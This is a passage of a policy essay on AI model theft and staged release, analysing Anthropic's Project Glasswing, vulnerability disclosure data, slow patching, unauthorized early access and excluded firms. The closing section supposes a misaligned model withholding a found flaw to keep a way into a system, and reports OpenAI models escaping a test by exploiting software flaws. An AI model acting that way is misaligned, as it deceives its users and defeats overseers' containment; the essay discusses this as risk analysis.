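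Theft appears in the model only as one way for adversaries to get a substitute. But the same reasoning suggests that theft is worse than publication in one respect, because it helps the thief and gives defenders nothing. Once a state has stolen a system, withholding it from the public no longer slows that state but still slows defenders. The company might then have a better case for publishing, if it knew about the theft and casual misuse wouldn't do too much harm.

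This model doesn't apply directly to a capability surge, because in it the lab has already finished its system and nobody uses a copy to build a better one.

### Six months to prepare

Alexander is fairly relaxed about open models because the best closed ones stay ahead. In Astral Codex Ten, he puts their lead at about six months, somewhat longer than Epoch AI's recent average, and expects it to last. He doesn't think anyone knows how to align AI yet. But if the leading companies learned how while open models remained dangerous, their aligned systems would have six months to warn people and prepare, and he expects the defenders to keep the advantage after that.

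If a thief took the newest model and published it, there would be no six-month delay, and the danger would arrive as soon as the thief had retrained the model. Aligning the original wouldn't help, because retraining could undo that too. If the company had kept the model secret, outsiders would have had no chance to study what it could do beforehand. Distillation undermines Alexander's argument less, because the copy takes time to train and may still be weaker than the original, as K3 was.

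The company might still have more chips than the thief and might soon have a better model, so defenders could remain stronger overall despite losing their warning.

Alexander worries more about criminals using open models, but he doesn't favour banning the models in advance. He expects the first serious attacks to be survivable but frightening enough to make governments act. He argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times more effective, though he accepts that progress might be too fast for anyone to attempt an attack in between.

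A leak during a surge would make that more likely. Criminals who had been using a model several months behind the best public models could suddenly get one well ahead of them. The first attack that alarmed the government might then be very large.

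## Project Glasswing and the value of a head start

Keeping a dangerous model private does more good if somebody uses the delay to prepare. In April 2026, Anthropic tried to create such a delay for Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing attacks that exploit them. Through a scheme called Project Glasswing, the company gave access only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had an equally capable tool. A leak to attackers would have shortened that head start. The project has left enough public records for researchers to measure some of the head start's value.

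### A release in stages

Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, which has a reputation for security, for 27 years. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely. Its eleven outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model.

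In June, Anthropic widened access to about 150 more organisations. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. On 6 October, Anthropic widened access again by opening a three-level programme to which security professionals could apply.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses game theory to estimate how long a laboratory should give defenders exclusive access before a public release. The estimate for Mythos Preview was about 168 days. That delay reduced the modelled frequency of attacks from 0.34 under immediate release to 0.27, and it also did better than never releasing Mythos Preview. Some period of early access remained the best choice in at least 80% of trials with different inputs. Anthropic's actual interval, from the April launch to the October programme, was 182 days, though it ended with wider vetted access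 rather than an unrestricted release.

According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Anthropic accidentally exposed a draft blog post about the model roughly two weeks before the launch. Some partners had already been using the model for several weeks by 7 April, so the leak did not lead to the programme. The leak warned attackers about the model but gave them no new ability.

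### What the participants found

Most software flaws that become public get an entry in an international register, usually when the software's maker publishes a fix. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) used these entries to compare 13 participants (IBM, which joined in May, and the launch partners, including Anthropic) with 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic bars companies under Chinese or Russian control from all its models, so none of the 267 could join. The comparison runs from October 2025 to September 2026, six months on each side of the launch.

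Before the launch, the average participant disclosed about 29 flaws a month. Mosk estimated how much faster the participants' counts grew than the Chinese firms', after allowing for each firm's usual level and for changes that affected everyone. The extra growth in log(1 + monthly count) was 0.784, which is a factor of 2.19 (e^0.784). The participants therefore slightly more than doubled their disclosures, adding about 36 a month each. High-impact flaws rose about two and a half times.

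The size of the effect depends a good deal on the comparison.

| Comparison | Period | Extra growth in participants' disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms | October 2025 to September 2026 | about 120% |
| The same firms plus nine Russian ones | October 2025 to September 2026 | about 120% |
| Only the 27 best-known Chinese firms | October 2025 to September 2026 | about 90% |
| 267 Chinese firms, allowing for a separate change from February | October 2025 to September 2026 | about 63% |
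| 26 large firms from other countries | October 2025 to May 2026 | about 40% |

The Russian firms hardly matter because they had only ten recorded flaws in the period. The February adjustment matters more. Chinese firms couldn't use Anthropic's earlier models either, so the doubling may include the effect of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. But partners already had Mythos Preview in March, so the adjustment probably assigns some of Mythos Preview's effect to Opus.

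The 26 other firms, such as Oracle and Intel, are in some ways a fairer comparison, since Anthropic's rules did not bar them from using its public models. The 40% estimate is fairly uncertain, and it covers only the first two months because some of these firms may have joined in June. The participants' advantage over Chinese firms was also smaller in those two months than later.

Before the launch, the average participant published about 4 flaws a month that its own staff had found. Afterwards, it published about 32 a month. This is good evidence that the model helped, although Anthropic chose the participants and they might have stepped up their searches anyway. Mosk also found no sign that the participants were releasing a backlog of old reports, or that China had tightened its rules on disclosure.

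### Where the outside researchers went

Many people who find software flaws don't work for the company that makes the software. They report what they find, often for a reward, and none of them had Mythos Preview. Mosk followed 7,237 of these outside researchers, all credited with at least one flaw in 2024. Compared with researchers who had never worked on participants' code, those who had worked only on that code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. They were as likely as before to report something in a given month, so they had moved to other code.

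This spread some of the benefit to firms without access, but the change per researcher was small. Those who had done most of their work on participants' code each reported about one fewer flaw there every two years, and part of that decline may have begun before the launch. Newcomers more than made up for the decline, and total outside reports to participants roughly tripled.

### Whether attackers lost anything

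Finding a flaw first is useful only if an attacker would otherwise have found and used it. The evidence on this is weaker. Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4% of participants' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms. But the number of exploited flaws did not clearly change relative to the 26 large firms from other countries. The share fell because participants published many more flaws that nobody was using.

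The extra disclosures neither brought an obvious wave of attacks nor visibly prevented attacks. Mosk's data can rule out a doubling in the number of exploited flaws, but not a moderate rise or fall. Any benefit may also take longer to appear, because before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the methods they used that summer.

### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

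A head start helps only to the extent that defenders finish fixing flaws. Mosk found no slowdown in fixing the flaws that participants disclosed, but most of the flaws the model found were never disclosed. In May, an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 participants.

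Repair was slowest in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Repair was still slow six months later, when VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixes among 37,966 findings from Anthropic's scans. Only 15 of those fixes were new since September.

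That comparison is harsh because most of the findings were unchecked. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives figures for a better one. Maintainers had received reports of about 5,100 confirmed flaws on Anthropic's public register and had fixed about 4% of them. Some may have fixed flaws without announcing it, and others spent their time on false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 described no security flaw.

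Companies repairing their own products could do much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. But Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports just over 9,300 patches for about 135,000 flaws that Anthropic and 33 partner organisations had found. Even if some patches fixed several flaws, most of the flaws remained unpatched.

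In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained about the low number of fixes and the data Anthropic was withholding. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. Independent tests suggest that it was at least better at exploiting them. On one test that Mosk cites, run by an American government centre, it scored 57.2, against 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 21.4 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2. Schneier's complaint about the missing data is harder to answer, since outsiders can't check claims about flaws that Anthropic hasn't published.

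### What a leak would have cost

Suppose defenders fix a constant share *r* of the remaining dangerous flaws each month. After *t* months, a fraction (1 − *r*)^*t* of the flaws is left for an attacker with a stolen model to find. In six months of secrecy, defenders would fix 74% of the flaws if *r* is 20%, but only 6% if *r* is 1%. At the 1% rate, a leak on the first day would do only slightly more damage than one in the sixth month.

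Each extra month of secrecy also becomes less valuable as the work proceeds. If defenders fix 20% of the remaining flaws each month, they fix a fifth of the original flaws in the first month and about a twentieth in the seventh. If they fix the worst flaws first, even more of the benefit comes early. New code brings new flaws, so the benefit may never fall to zero, but a leak soon after launch is likely to do much more harm than a late one.

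A head start that defenders use well also makes a later theft less harmful, because repairs keep working after a leak. In the worked example of companies X and Y, stealing the model could wipe out X's whole lead. But if someone had stolen Mythos Preview in September, Mozilla's 271 repairs would still have protected every user who had installed them.

A shortage of chips would protect defenders less here than in a race to build the next model, because an attacker may need only one good flaw while defenders have to search all their code. A thief might not even need the model. Glasswing produced a large store of confirmed flaws that nobody had repaired, and a leaked list of them could be immediately useful to criminals, which is why Anthropic withheld the details. The list would remain dangerous until the flaws were repaired.

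### Outsiders on the first day

The participants did not have fully exclusive access even at the start. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group of outsiders began using Mythos Preview on launch day. About two weeks later, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the group still had access and had used the model continuously, but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

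Neither account describes anyone copying the weights, so Anthropic could still hope to cut off the group's access. The apparent lack of harm is reassuring about these users, but it doesn't show that the controls were adequate. A criminal group that got in the same way would have had the model before most of the world's defenders did.

### The case of those left out

Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need access to the best security tools. About 200 organisations had Mythos Preview at the time. According to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, the project's new members came from countries friendly to the United States.

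Secrecy delays attacks on a firm outside the group but doesn't give it an equal tool to prepare with, so its security flaws are still there when attackers catch up. A Chinese manufacturer could also object that a hostile government might get to use the model first, a reasonable worry given that Anthropic had discussed the model's offensive abilities with American officials. Wider access would have protected such a firm, much as a downloadable model protected Hugging Face in July.

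Leaving these firms unprotected can also hurt people beyond these companies. The Chinese products that attackers exploit are mostly routers and cameras, which criminals link into networks to attack others.

But there is a serious argument against giving Chinese companies access to Mythos Preview. Chinese rules require companies to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within two days, often long before a fix is ready. If Anthropic had given those companies the model, the Chinese state might have received a steady supply of reports on unfixed flaws in products that people use around the world.

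A leak would be a poor way to help the firms excluded from Project Glasswing, because attackers would get the model at the same time and nobody could fix vulnerabilities first. Anthropic could instead share the model's findings without sharing the model, as it does when it scans open-source projects that excluded firms also use. But one American company would still decide what to scan and when to report the findings.

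### Biology and misaligned AI

Anthropic expects future models to raise similar dilemmas in other fields, but a head start is unusually useful in software. The tool that finds a flaw can often help fix it, the software's maker can test the fix immediately, and millions of computers can install it within days.

Biological defence has no equivalent to a software patch. If a model showed how to make a dangerous virus, defenders might need to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine, which could take far longer than six months. Giving many organisations the model to study the threat would also create more chances for misuse. Defenders could use the time to take general precautions, such as improving ventilation and checking orders for synthetic DNA. But most of the benefit of secrecy would come from keeping the knowledge away from attackers. That benefit would not shrink as quickly as it does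 when programmers are fixing flaws, so a late leak could be nearly as bad as an early one.

If the model were misaligned, the model itself would be a danger. Giving it to 200 organisations would put it inside 200 more networks, and those organisations would be using it to check code, not studying its goals. It could leave a flaw unreported to keep a way into a system. The developer would need its head start for alignment research, and could not measure progress simply by counting repairs.

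Glasswing could still help a little with this problem. In the July breach, OpenAI's models got out of their test by exploiting software flaws. Each flaw that defenders fix gives a misaligned model, or a spy looking for its weights, one fewer to exploit.
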